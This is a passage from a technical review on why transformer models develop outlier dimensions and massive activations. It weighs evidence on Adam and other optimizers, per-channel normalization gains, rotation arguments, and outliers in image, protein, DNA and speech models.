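| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as in the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

If normalization has a single gain, the model with the shared rotation is the ordinary model seen from other coordinates. With exact arithmetic, the weights, gradients and Adam steps would all be the same, so heavy tails would have to reappear in the coordinates where the blocks do their computation. The only real difference is that the program now adds the blocks' outputs together in rotated coordinates, where no single value is extreme. The experiment is therefore a good test of the rounding hypothesis and provides strong evidence against it,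 but it provides little evidence about Adam in particular.

When the matrices were rotated independently, the heavy tails nearly disappeared, although the text, model size and optimizer were unchanged. Adam's updates still depended on the stored coordinates of each matrix, but these now corresponded to different directions in the stream for each matrix. Ordinary text and Adam together are thus not enough to produce outliers in a model of this kind, because the layers must also share their coordinates. Elhage and colleagues describe the layers as "colluding" to establish the outliers. The model performed equally well with independent rotations, which shows that a model can do without outliers.

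"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" attributes outlier dimensions to Adam because it was the strongest coordinate-dependent operation left after the others had been excluded. The paper calls this conclusion provisional, since a mechanism it did not consider might also contribute, and it does not include a model trained with SGD. Caples and Neuhaus, and separately Kaul and colleagues, later trained models with SGD and found kurtosis close to 3.

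### Gains for each coordinate

The argument assumes a single gain for all channels, but BERT, GPT-2 and the Llama models have a separate gain for each channel. Scaling each channel separately and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. In a trained pre-norm model, one can avoid this problem by multiplying the gains into the weights that take the stream as input and then rotating, as Ashkboos and colleagues do.

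Training is another matter, because the gains are then separate weights with their own gradients. Take the simplest case, a gain γ that multiplies a single weight w. Only the product γw affects the output. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to that product, one small SGD step changes the product by roughly

$$-\eta\,(\gamma^2 + w^2)\,G$$

A coordinate with a larger gain therefore learns faster, even without Adam. In a model with per-channel gains, SGD could in principle make some coordinates behave differently from the rest, and the training text could influence how much they differ. We can't tell from the formula whether the effect is large.

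Outliers can appear without per-channel gains. He and colleagues went further than Elhage and colleagues by removing the trainable gains altogether, and the resulting model had the highest channel kurtosis of the pre-norm models they compared. Gains may still be sufficient to cause outliers. Kaul and colleagues built a variant of Adam, called OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes the Adam step in the rotated basis and rotates the step back, so its special directions no longer coincide with the coordinate axes. They used it to train GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters.

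| Optimizer | Normalization | Attention | Average per-token kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, per-channel gains | softmax-1 | 230.4 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 140.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, per-channel gains | softmax-1 | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm, per-channel gains | softmax-1 | 188.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | ordinary softmax | 323.0 |

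Under OrthoAdam, per-channel gains raised the kurtosis from 3.0 to 188 or more, so Adam's usual coordinates are not the only possible source of a privileged basis. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) also treat gains as a separate source. They identify a third source in a vocabulary table that developers still train with Adam after switching the rest of the model to another optimizer.

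The last row is puzzling because softmax works on attention scores, which don't change when the stream is rotated, so it shouldn't be able to single out a coordinate. In longer runs with ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam and a single gain, the average kurtosis was 446 at the first token and 20 at the others. The exception therefore mostly concerns massive activations rather than outlier dimensions. Something must still have aligned those activations with the axes, but we can't tell what from the rotation argument.

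LayerNorm's mean subtraction matters less. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that mean subtraction singles out only the direction in which all coordinates are equal. That direction lies at the same angle to every axis, so it gives no coordinate an advantage.

The placement of the gains matters more. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that a rotation no longer preserves the model's function if per-channel gains act on a block's output before the model adds it to the stream. A rotation doesn't preserve it in BERT either, where the gains act on the stream itself. The argument therefore can't rule out the text as the cause of BERT's outliers at positions 308 and 381.

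### Direction but not length

Rotations preserve lengths, so the argument can't explain why a long shared component exists or why one token's vector is much longer than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations at the first token give its vector a length of nearly 3,000. A random rotation would spread this length over 4,096 coordinates, each with a typical magnitude of about 46. The token would no longer have outlier coordinates, but its values would still be much larger than those of other tokens, which are mostly below 1. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations, which don't change a model's output, to make trained models easier to quantize.

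An identity from He and colleagues separates the two issues. Let $x_\alpha$ be the vector of token α, take n tokens, and scale the vectors so that the average squared value is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\,\kappa_{\text{channel}} + \sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sum_\alpha x_{\alpha i}\,x_{\alpha j}\Big)^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\,(x_\alpha\cdot x_\beta)^2$$

The right side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are, and rotation doesn't change it. If all tokens share a long component, the right side is large, so the left side must be equally large. The left side can reach that total if a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, which raises the first term, or if many coordinates rise and fall together, which raises the second. Rotating the stream shifts the total between the two terms.

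He and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters using Adam. The layer with the highest channel kurtosis, which peaked above 1,000, also had the most similar tokens, with an average similarity above 0.8. The researchers add that the link between similarity and outliers depends on whether the optimizer scales each weight separately, as the rotation argument would suggest.

### Why the values concentrate

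An optimizer that treats the axes as special could just as well create a privileged basis without outliers, by spreading values evenly over the axes. In the two-dimensional example, a gradient 10 degrees from an axis produces a step at 45 degrees, so Adam makes the two coordinates more equal. If a residual vector consisted entirely of such steps, all its coordinates would have the same magnitude, with mixed signs, and its per-token kurtosis would be 1.

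Breaking the symmetry doesn't always lead to outliers. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training, and it breaks the symmetry when applied to a block's output because it acts on each coordinate separately. But it reduced outliers in a model with 125 million parameters, where the average channel kurtosis rose from 25.6 to 46.7 when He and colleagues removed dropout.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* suggests that a model could use a component concentrated in one coordinate to control the scale of the others. Normalization divides the whole vector by its size, so one very large coordinate makes all the others smaller. A per-channel gain can then remove the large coordinate itself. In one of the models in the study, the outlier was at coordinate 304, where the gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed near 1. A component spread over all coordinates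 would be harder to remove, because no single gain could do it.

This is a plausible reason for concentration in models with per-channel gains, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a single gain and its tails were at least as heavy. Caples and Neuhaus list as an open question exactly how Adam aligns features with coordinates, and He and colleagues have since analysed how kurtosis grows from one training step to the next. Any answer also has to explain the result with independent rotations, where Adam trained every matrix in the usual way but the tails were only slight because the layers no longer shared their coordinates.

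## What happens when the optimizer is changed

If Adam aligns large values with single coordinates, a model trained on the same text with a different optimizer should have no outlier dimensions. Elhage and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2023 but did not train such a model. Other researchers have since compared Adam with several alternatives. Each comparison used the same training data for every optimizer, so token frequencies can't explain the differences between the resulting models.

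### SGD instead of Adam

In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus ran the most direct test. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. They measured excess kurtosis, which is per-token kurtosis minus 3, so a value of 0 gives no sign of a privileged basis. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD.

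Both models reached the same loss, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps. Equal loss matters because outliers grow during training, and a model that has learned little might lack them for that reason alone. Caples and Neuhaus call their result conclusive, though they describe only one run with each optimizer. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is strong evidence that skewed text alone does not produce outlier dimensions, at least in a small model trained on simple stories.

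Kaul and colleagues tested more optimizers on 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models trained on web text. They first removed other possible causes of outliers. The models had no biases in their linear layers and a single gain in each normalization layer. In attention, they replaced softmax with a variant called softmax-1:

$$\text{softmax-1}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax-1 adds 1 to the softmax denominator, so the attention weights can sum to less than 1 and a head can attend to almost nothing. This is equivalent to adding a token that always scores 0 and passes on no information. In one comparison, softmax-1 reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%.

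| Optimizer | Training steps | Perplexity | Per-token kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 40,000 | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 40,000 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 320,000 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 320,000 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 40,000 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

RMSProp divides each gradient by its typical size, as Adam does, but doesn't average the gradients themselves over time. The model trained with RMSProp had a kurtosis of 70.5, which shows that the division is enough to produce outliers.

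The run with plain SGD is weak evidence, because that model predicted text much worse than the others. SGD with momentum is a better comparison because it reached a lower perplexity than Adam, though only with eight times as many steps. The longer training does not explain its low kurtosis, because when Kaul and colleagues trained the same kind of model with Adam for 320,000 steps, kurtosis for tokens after the first was still 144. That Adam model's perplexity fell to 22.7, so SGD with momentum was well behind Adam after an equal number of steps.

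He and colleagues avoided this difference in speed by choosing a task on which SGD and Adam learn about equally fast. They trained a six-layer network without attention to classify small images. With Adam, channel kurtosis peaked at around 40 in individual layers. With SGD it was always lower, and in the version with normalization layers it fell during training. SGD's slow progress on text is therefore unlikely to be the reason it produces fewer outliers. But 40 is far below the values that He and colleagues found in language models, so the results from this network may not apply to them.

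### OrthoAdam and its exceptions

Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam to learn as fast as Adam while taking Adam's steps in randomly rotated coordinates. It nearly did, with perplexity rising only from 26.6 to 26.8, and the outliers disappeared. Because both optimizers ran for the same number of steps, this comparison is better evidence than the SGD runs that Adam's usual coordinates cause the outliers.

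OrthoAdam draws a separate rotation for each weight matrix, so the directions that Adam favours no longer lie on the axes and are no longer the same across layers. Elhage and colleagues had found that independent rotations nearly remove the heavy tails, so the mismatch between layers may be enough to prevent outliers. Using one rotation of the residual stream for all matrices would separate the effects of the two changes. If outliers only require the layers to share some set of favoured directions, they should reappear along the rotated ones.

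In the short runs, OrthoAdam worked only when combined with softmax-1 and a single gain. In longer runs, the effect depended on the type of model.

| Model (130 million parameters) | Change | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 22.9 | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 | softmax-1 | 22.7 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446.4 | 20.2 |
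| GPT-2 | Both | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 design | None | 17.4 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2 design | softmax-1 | 17.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama 2 design | OrthoAdam | 17.4 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Llama 2 design | Both | 17.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone removes most of the kurtosis at later positions, and softmax-1 alone removes none of it. This supports Kaul and colleagues' view that outlier dimensions and first-token attention have separate causes. The results for the Llama 2 design do not fit this view. OrthoAdam alone has no effect there, but adding it to softmax-1 reduces kurtosis at later positions from 181.2 to 6.9.

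Kaul and colleagues don't explain this result. Llama's type of feed-forward block may produce outliers in some other way. It is a known source of outliers, so He and colleagues left it out of their own Llama-style models. But this would not explain why OrthoAdam works so well when combined with softmax-1. The OrthoAdam and Adam models also agree to within 2% on all reported measures, including the largest activations and the share of heads dominated by the first token. Two different optimizers would rarely produce such similar models, so there may be an error in the run or the table.

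With both softmax-1 and OrthoAdam, kurtosis at later positions fell from 162 to 3.1 in a model with 350 million parameters and from 352 to 3.0 in one with 1.4 billion. Perplexity stayed about the same. Kaul and colleagues did not train models of these sizes with OrthoAdam alone, so the results don't show how much of the drop is due to the optimizer. The optimizer probably caused most of it, since softmax-1 alone did not lower kurtosis at later positions in any of the smaller models.

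### Making Adam less adaptive

Researchers can also weaken Adam's scaling by raising ε, a small constant in its update rule. Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by √v + ε, where √v is the typical size of that weight's gradient. If one weight has a typical gradient of 10⁻⁴ and another has 10⁻⁶, both move by almost the full learning rate with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. With an ε of 10⁻⁵, the first moves by 91% of the learning rate and the second by only 9%. A larger ε makes Adam behave more like SGD, which would move the first weight a hundred times as far as the second.

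In 130-million-parameter models trained on code, He et al. found that raising ε from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ steadily reduced channel kurtosis. Changing ε below 10⁻⁶ made less difference. Most of these models learned about as fast as before, so slower learning can't explain the whole effect. At 7 billion parameters, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but the model learned much more slowly.

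A lower learning rate also reduced outliers. When He and colleagues cut the maximum rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 in the small model and from 0.001 to 0.0006 in one with 1.2 billion parameters, neither model learned more slowly. Outliers thus depend on Adam's settings as well as on whether developers use it. Published models are therefore harder to compare, because they differ in these settings as well as in their training text.

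### Adam in learned coordinates

He and colleagues also tested optimizers that choose their coordinates from the gradients. For a weight matrix with gradient G, the optimizer Shampoo keeps running averages of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$. The eigenvectors of these two averages form rotation matrices $U_L$ and $U_R$, which line up with the main directions of recent gradients. SOAP, a newer optimizer based on Shampoo, computes

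$$G' = U_L^\top\, G\, U_R$$

It then takes an Adam step using G′ and rotates the step back. The experiments updated the rotations every ten steps.

To separate the effect of rotation from the rest of the update rule, He and colleagues compared Adam with SOAP, and compared AdaFactor, a lower-memory approximation of Adam, with a version that works in Shampoo's rotated coordinates. The models' normalization had no trainable gains, so per-channel gains could not have caused the outliers. SOAP and the rotated AdaFactor both produced much lower kurtosis than their unrotated counterparts, and SOAP's advantage over Adam held at several batch sizes. The rotated optimizers also needed fewer steps to reach a given loss, so avoiding outliers does not require slower learning.

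In another experiment, He and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on books and Wikipedia. They compared a standard pre-norm model, the same model with gates added to its attention heads, and their own Outlier Protected block, which has no standard normalization layers. The block scales down what it adds to the residual stream and normalizes the queries and keys in attention to keep training stable. The table gives the average channel kurtosis, with the perplexity in brackets. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above, except that the SOAP row returns to an ε of 10⁻⁸.

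| Training settings | Standard pre-norm | Gated attention | Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, with dropout | 25.6 (16.00) | 4.5 (15.63) | 3.6 (15.64) |
| Dropout removed | 46.7 (15.53) | 28.8 (15.08) | 7.1 (15.15) |
| Learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 61.4 (15.40) | 28.8 (14.99) | 12.0 (14.96) |
| ε raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 (15.19) | 16.0 (14.78) | 6.0 (14.89) |
| SOAP instead of Adam | 5.1 (14.80) | 16.7 (14.65) | 1.2 (14.71) |

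SOAP ran with the smaller ε, so the fairest comparison is with the third row. SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 in the standard model and from 12.0 to 1.2 in the Outlier Protected one. In the gated model, kurtosis fell only from 28.8 to 16.7, about as much as it did when ε was raised with Adam. Something other than Adam's usual coordinates must therefore keep the gated model's kurtosis high. Per-channel gains are one possible cause, since they produced outliers under OrthoAdam, but they do not explain why the standard model improved so much more. The table gives one run per setting, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

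The Outlier Protected column is evidence that Adam alone does not explain the outliers. These models were trained on the same text with the same optimizer as the gated models, and predicted it about as well, but their kurtosis never exceeded 12. The pattern held at 7 billion parameters, where the pre-norm model's kurtosis exceeded 600 and the Outlier Protected model's stayed under 10 with the same loss.

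He et al. also moved from the standard design to their own one step at a time, using Adam and three random seeds. Near the start of the network, kurtosis peaked at 132 in the standard model. Scaling down what the blocks add to the residual stream reduced the peak to 46, and normalizing queries and keys as well reduced it to 13. In the full Outlier Protected design it was 4. Part of this drop came before they removed any normalization layer, so other parts of the architecture also matter.

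### How a coordinate grows during training

Kaul and colleagues trace outliers to large weights in the matrices that feed-forward blocks use to write to the residual stream. In a model trained with Adam, they compared the size of the weights that write to each coordinate with Adam's running average of their squared gradients. The average was unusually small wherever the weights were unusually large. They argue that the small average led to the large weights. Adam divides each weight's update by the square root of this average, so a weight with small gradients can take disproportionately large steps, especially early in training when the averages are still unreliable.

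The measurements don't show whether the small gradients came before the large values, and large values could themselves cause small gradients. If one coordinate makes up nearly all of a token's vector, increasing it further mostly makes the vector longer, and the next normalization layer removes the extra length. The loss then hardly depends on the coordinate, so the gradients of the weights that write to it become small. Under SGD, these weights would nearly stop moving, but Adam would divide the small gradients by their small typical size and keep moving the weights at almost full speed. Both explanations could hold, in which case growth in the coordinate would cause further growth.

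He and colleagues analysed growth in a different way. Let $q_j$ be the average square of coordinate j over all tokens. Channel kurtosis is then the average of $q_j^2$ divided by the square of the average $q_j$, so it rises when a few of the $q_j$ outgrow the rest. Suppose one training step changes a token's value $x_j$ by $\Delta_j$, and let a bar denote an average over tokens. The step changes $q_j$ to $q_j + a_j + b_j$, where

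$$a_j = 2\,\overline{x_j\Delta_j}, \qquad b_j = \overline{\Delta_j^2}$$

The change in $q_j^2$ is therefore

$$2q_ja_j \;+\; \left(2q_jb_j + a_j^2\right) \;+\; \text{smaller terms}$$

The first term is proportional to the size of the step and can be positive or negative, while the bracket is proportional to its square and is never negative. The bracket also contains $q_j$, so the same change adds more at a coordinate that is already large.

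In a pre-norm model trained without momentum, the bracket accounted for most of the growth. This fits the effect of the learning rate, since halving the rate makes the bracket a quarter as large at each step and so halves its total contribution over twice as many steps. A larger ε and SOAP also made the bracket smaller. In the Outlier Protected model the bracket was large too, but the first term was negative and the average $q_j$ grew, so kurtosis rose much less.

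With Adam's usual momentum, the first term dominated instead. Momentum carries part of each step into later steps, so a coordinate tends to keep moving in the same direction. Growth that would otherwise appear in the bracket can then appear in the first term. The analysis therefore explains growth without momentum better than growth under the settings most developers use. It also takes the changes $\Delta_j$ from training as given and doesn't predict which coordinates will receive them.

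### Muon

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is now the main rival to Adam for training large models. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) cites several studies in which Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW for the same amount of computation. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes how it works. Muon keeps a running total M of a weight matrix's recent gradients, in which older ones count for less, and moves the weights in the direction

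$$O \approx (MM^\top)^{-1/2}\,M$$

This makes the step about equally large along all the main directions of M, whereas Adam evens out the steps of individual weights. If a rotation Q acts on the output side of the matrix, M becomes QM and the step becomes

$$(QMM^\top Q^\top)^{-1/2}\,QM = Q\,(MM^\top)^{-1/2}\,M$$

Muon learns much faster than SGD, but its step rotates with the weights, as SGD's does. According to the rotation argument, Muon should therefore not favour the coordinate axes.

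Developers who replace Adam usually still use it to train the vocabulary table and the biases, so the model can still have a privileged basis. Park and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model is the best evidence that replacing Adam prevents outliers in long training runs, but it does not isolate the optimizer's effect, because they also addressed gains and the vocabulary table as sources of outliers. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon, would be a useful test case.

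Switching to Muon after training with AdamW reduces outliers much less than using Muon from the start. *S2D* reports that SigLIP2, an image model trained with AdamW, still had large outliers after fine-tuning with Muon. This is consistent with Adam's effect on a model persisting after the optimizer is changed.

*S2D* attributes extreme magnitudes to long training with AdamW. Its main evidence is a comparison of three image models with the same architecture. Outliers grew from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, as did the amount of training. The largest singular value of one weight matrix, which limits how much the matrix can amplify its input, rose from 3.1 to 4.9 to 10.8. But all three models were trained with AdamW, and they differ in training data and method, so the comparison can't show that the optimizer caused the growth.

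The measurements also come from inside the feed-forward blocks, where individual units are special whichever optimizer is used. A second experiment gives better evidence that the model doesn't need such extreme values. Penalizing the largest singular values during fine-tuning cut the largest activation in one layer from 1,166 to 615, while image classification accuracy stayed at 85.0%.

### Spread out or removed

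Low kurtosis shows that no coordinate stands out, but the vectors could still share a large component spread over many coordinates. The largest activations that Kaul and colleagues report allow a rough check. A rotation would turn a single large value A among d coordinates into many values of typical size A/√d. The largest of these would be about 3.4 to 3.6 times that size in models of this width. If replacing Adam only rotated the vectors, the largest activation should match this estimate.

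| Model and change | Largest activation with Adam | Estimate for a rotation alone | Largest activation after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million, OrthoAdam | 432 | about 52 | 43.5 |
| 130 million, SGD with momentum | 432 | about 52 | 17.8 |
| 350 million, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 | 3,801 | about 410 | 333 |
| 1.4 billion, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 | 7,051 | about 570 | 132 |

(The 130-million-parameter figures cover all positions, and the others leave out the first token.)

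In two of the three OrthoAdam models, a rotation alone would explain most of the drop. In the largest model and under SGD, the vectors also became much shorter. Shorter vectors aren't necessarily less similar to one another across tokens, because normalization removes length before the next block processes them.

He et al. measured how similar token representations were to one another under Adam, AdaFactor and their rotated versions. Tokens were more similar under the rotated optimizers, even though kurtosis was much lower. By the identity that links kurtosis to similarity, the shared component had to appear elsewhere, and it appeared as many coordinates rising and falling together. In these models, changing the optimizer spread the shared component out without removing it. This supports the account in which Adam determines how the component aligns with the coordinate axes and something else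 creates it.

The other factor need not be token frequency, since attention and normalization can also make tokens more similar. These experiments show that ordinary text is not sufficient for outlier dimensions. But none of them changed the text, so skewed token frequencies could still be necessary for a long shared component.

It is also unclear what outlier coordinates represent. Kaul and colleagues suspect that they correspond to nothing meaningful, partly because the same coordinates are large whatever the input. But coordinates that constantly push the model towards common words would also be large for every input, and Macocco and colleagues found such a push in the outlier dimensions of several models. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that outlier coordinates line up with features found by sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a model's vectors into interpretable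 parts.

With SGD, it is unclear whether the component is spread out or missing. Neither Caples and Neuhaus nor Kaul and colleagues report the average vector or the similarity between tokens. Measuring both on the TinyStories model would take little compute, since the Adam version trains in under 15 minutes on a single GPU and the SGD version reaches the same loss.

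## Outliers in images, proteins, audio and random inputs

The optimizer experiments held the training data fixed, and nearly all of that data was text or code. Transformers can also be trained on images, proteins, DNA and sound, none of which are made up of words. If those transformers develop outliers too, skewed word frequencies can't be necessary for outliers to form.

### A vision transformer, a protein model and an audio model

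In 2022, Puccetti and colleagues looked for outliers beyond language. Their image model was ViT-base, a vision transformer from Google. It cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and computes a starting vector from the pixels of each patch, so it has no vocabulary table. Two coordinates, 187 and 759, had unusually large parameters across the layers. The team deleted both and measured how well the model then sorted images into 10 classes (CIFAR-10) and 100 classes (CIFAR-100).

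| Coordinates deleted | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 92.5 |
| Two random ones | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| 759 | 98.6 | 92.3 |
| 187 | 98.6 | 90.5 |
| 187 and 759 | 98.5 | 84.9 |

Deleting both coordinates lowered the CIFAR-100 score by 7.6 points, over three times the sum of the drops from deleting each one separately. In the same kind of test, BERT's MNLI score fell by 26 points. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the image tasks are easier, and that with only ten classes the model can keep the classes far enough apart to still work without the coordinates.

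They found no outliers in ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, or in Wav2Vec, trained on audio. They attributed this to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens, compared with tens of thousands in language models, and took it as a hint that the distribution of the training data is central to the phenomenon.

The vision transformer doesn't fit this explanation well, because it has outliers but no vocabulary. A small vocabulary can also have uneven token frequencies. The most common amino acid is roughly eight times as common as the rarest, which is a mild skew. Wav2Vec's small vocabulary consists mainly of the letters it outputs after fine-tuning for transcription, while its input is a continuous sound wave.

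The models also differ in other ways that could affect outliers. Wav2Vec passes the sound through convolutional layers before the transformer, and it is trained to pick the true continuation of a masked stretch from several candidates, while BERT is trained to predict masked words. ESM's training task is close to BERT's, but its size, data and length of training are different. Puccetti and colleagues count a dimension as an outlier only if deleting it damages the model, so they would have missed large values that the models hardly used. They also give no coordinate sizes for the protein and audio models, which could have revealed such values.

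### Later protein, DNA and speech models

Lu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized and continuous embedding compressions of protein sequence and structure*, found outliers in the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM2, a later protein model in the same family. The largest values in a layer were up to 3,000 times the median, and they grew from layer to layer.

ESMFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, mixes the outputs of all ESM2 layers into one vector of 1,024 numbers for each amino acid. Lu and colleagues found that coordinates 37, 274 and 641 of this vector were very large at every position, whatever the protein. They call these massive activations, but coordinates that are large for every token fit the definition of outlier dimensions better. When Lu and colleagues set the three coordinates to zero, the average TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match between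 two shapes, fell from 0.97 to 0.14 in a sample of 64 proteins.

A vocabulary of about 20 amino acids therefore doesn't prevent outliers, so it is no longer a good explanation for the earlier null result. The original ESM may still have had no outliers, since Lu and colleagues tested a different model.

*Fast and Low-Cost Genomic Foundation Models via Outlier Removal* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) retrained DNABERT-2, a BERT-style DNA model with 117 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 4,096 pieces of DNA, built by repeatedly joining neighbouring pieces that often occur together. With softmax, the retrained model had an average kurtosis of 270.9. Using softmax-1 from the start of training lowered this by 92%. In GPT-2, by contrast, softmax-1 barely changed kurtosis beyond the first token. Switching DNABERT-2 to softmax-1 only for the last 40,000 training steps halved the largest value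 but left the average at 251.4, so outliers seem hard to remove by changing the design after they have formed.

The official copy of DNABERT-2 had an average kurtosis of only 39.7 and performed better on the biological tasks. Two models of the same design, both trained on DNA, thus differed almost sevenfold in average kurtosis. A difference of that size between a language model and a protein model would be weak evidence that words and amino acids affect outliers differently, unless the training settings matched.

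In *Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization* (2024), Wagner, Baumann and colleagues trained smaller copies of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which has an encoder that processes sound and a decoder that writes text. In the last decoder layer of one copy, two of 1,280 coordinates accounted for about 15% of all outliers. Word frequency could be responsible, because the decoder predicts words. The last encoder layer also had a range of values too wide for accurate 8-bit storage, even with gates added to its attention. The encoder receives only sound, though it learns from errors in the predicted text.

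XLSR-53, a version of Wav2Vec, provides cleaner evidence because its main training used 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages and no text. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found that randomly chosen vectors from this model had an average cosine similarity of 0.46, whereas vectors pointing in unrelated directions would have a value near 0. A few coordinates also had average values far above the median. The model therefore has both a shared component and large individual coordinates, which is evidence against the idea that Wav2Vec-style models lack outliers. However, the study selected coordinates by size and not by the damage from deleting them.

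### The same kind of transformer on text and on images

He et al. trained language models on four kinds of text: computer code, books, a mixture of books and Wikipedia, and educational web pages. Their conclusions about which designs and optimizer settings reduce outliers held for all four, so outliers are not limited to ordinary prose. But code and web pages both have a few very common tokens and many rare ones, so these experiments don't test what happens without that skew. They also varied model size and training length along with the text.

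He and colleagues also trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled photographs, using AdamW and a standard pre-norm design. Channel kurtosis, averaged over the layers, peaked at about 20 and then fell sharply. In their language models of similar size it rose much higher, for example to 132 near the start of a model trained on code. They conclude that neither the architecture nor AdamW explains the difference.

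This is some of the better evidence that the data affects how large outliers become, but the comparison isn't controlled. The vision transformer classified whole images instead of predicting the next token, had no causal mask, and was trained on the same images 150 times. Its maximum learning rate was 0.000375, compared with 0.001 for the code models, and He and colleagues had found that lower rates reduce outliers.

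Their image network without attention gives a smaller but more direct clue. When they trained it with Adam, outliers appeared in the residual stream only after they whitened the inputs, which removes correlations between input features. Whitening adds no words and doesn't change the optimizer. They take the result as a sign that properties of the data matter, and note that a language model's vocabulary vectors start out independent of one another, which has a similar effect.

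### What images have in place of common words

Images have no words, but they can still be repetitive, since a photograph may contain dozens of nearly identical patches of sky or wall. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) describes patch tokens with unusually long vectors in DINOv2, an image model from Meta. Giving the model four extra tokens with no image content, called registers, removed the long vectors from the patch tokens. They appeared in the registers instead.

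*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the original claims, including that the long vectors appear in regions with redundant visual information and that they hold little about their own patch and more about the image as a whole. Such patches resemble full stops in a text because they are common and a model can overwrite them with little loss. Images can therefore have a version of the same imbalance as text, though their patches are harder to count than words. For patches, as for delimiters, it is unclear whether what matters is that they are common or that they can be overwritten. The attention-sink survey by Su and colleagues cites work that traced outliers in vision transformers, as in BERT, to attention heads that learn to do nothing.

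The pattern is different in diffusion transformers, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that massive activations occur at first tokens and delimiters in language models, at redundant background patches in vision transformers, and at all image patches in diffusion transformers. Since the activations in diffusion transformers are large at every patch, they can't be a response to redundant patches in particular. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports massive activations in every layer of DiT-XL and across model sizes.

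Diffusion transformers also have a likely source of outliers in their design. They multiply each coordinate of a block's output by a separate factor before adding the output to the residual stream. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) found that the outlier coordinates also had large factors. As with gains applied to a block's output, the rotation argument doesn't apply to a model with these factors, so even SGD could favour some coordinates. The finding doesn't establish whether the large factors appeared before the outliers.

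Researchers also disagree about what these values do. The 2025 paper on local detail links them to fine texture, while *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) describes them as the main carriers of an image's meaning.

### Random noise in a trained language model

Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim against the data account in *TWEO*, where they call extreme outliers data-independent. They count values above about 1,000 as extreme and set aside values around 10 as perhaps unavoidable, so their argument concerns massive activations more than coordinates that are moderately large for most tokens.

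They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, in three conditions.

| Model | Input | Largest activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Real text | Above 1,000 in most layers |
| Untrained, with random weights | Real text | Below 10 |
| Trained | Random Gaussian noise | Still extreme, above 1,000 |

Liang and colleagues reason that noise has no common words or delimiters, so if the outliers persist at about the same scale, properties of the data can't be their root cause. They also point to vision transformers, whose patches have no equivalent of a very frequent special token. They attribute the outliers to the interaction of architecture, optimizer and training dynamics, but accept that the data may amplify the effect.

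Random input vectors contain no words, but one of them still comes first, and in larger Qwen models nearly any token in the first position triggers massive activations. The test therefore can't show whether the trained model responds to that position or would amplify noise anywhere. Even so, it is a little surprising that noise produces outliers, because the few tokens that don't trigger massive activations in the first position have vectors that have stayed nearly random. The scale of the noise may affect the result.

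### How two weight matrices produce an extreme value

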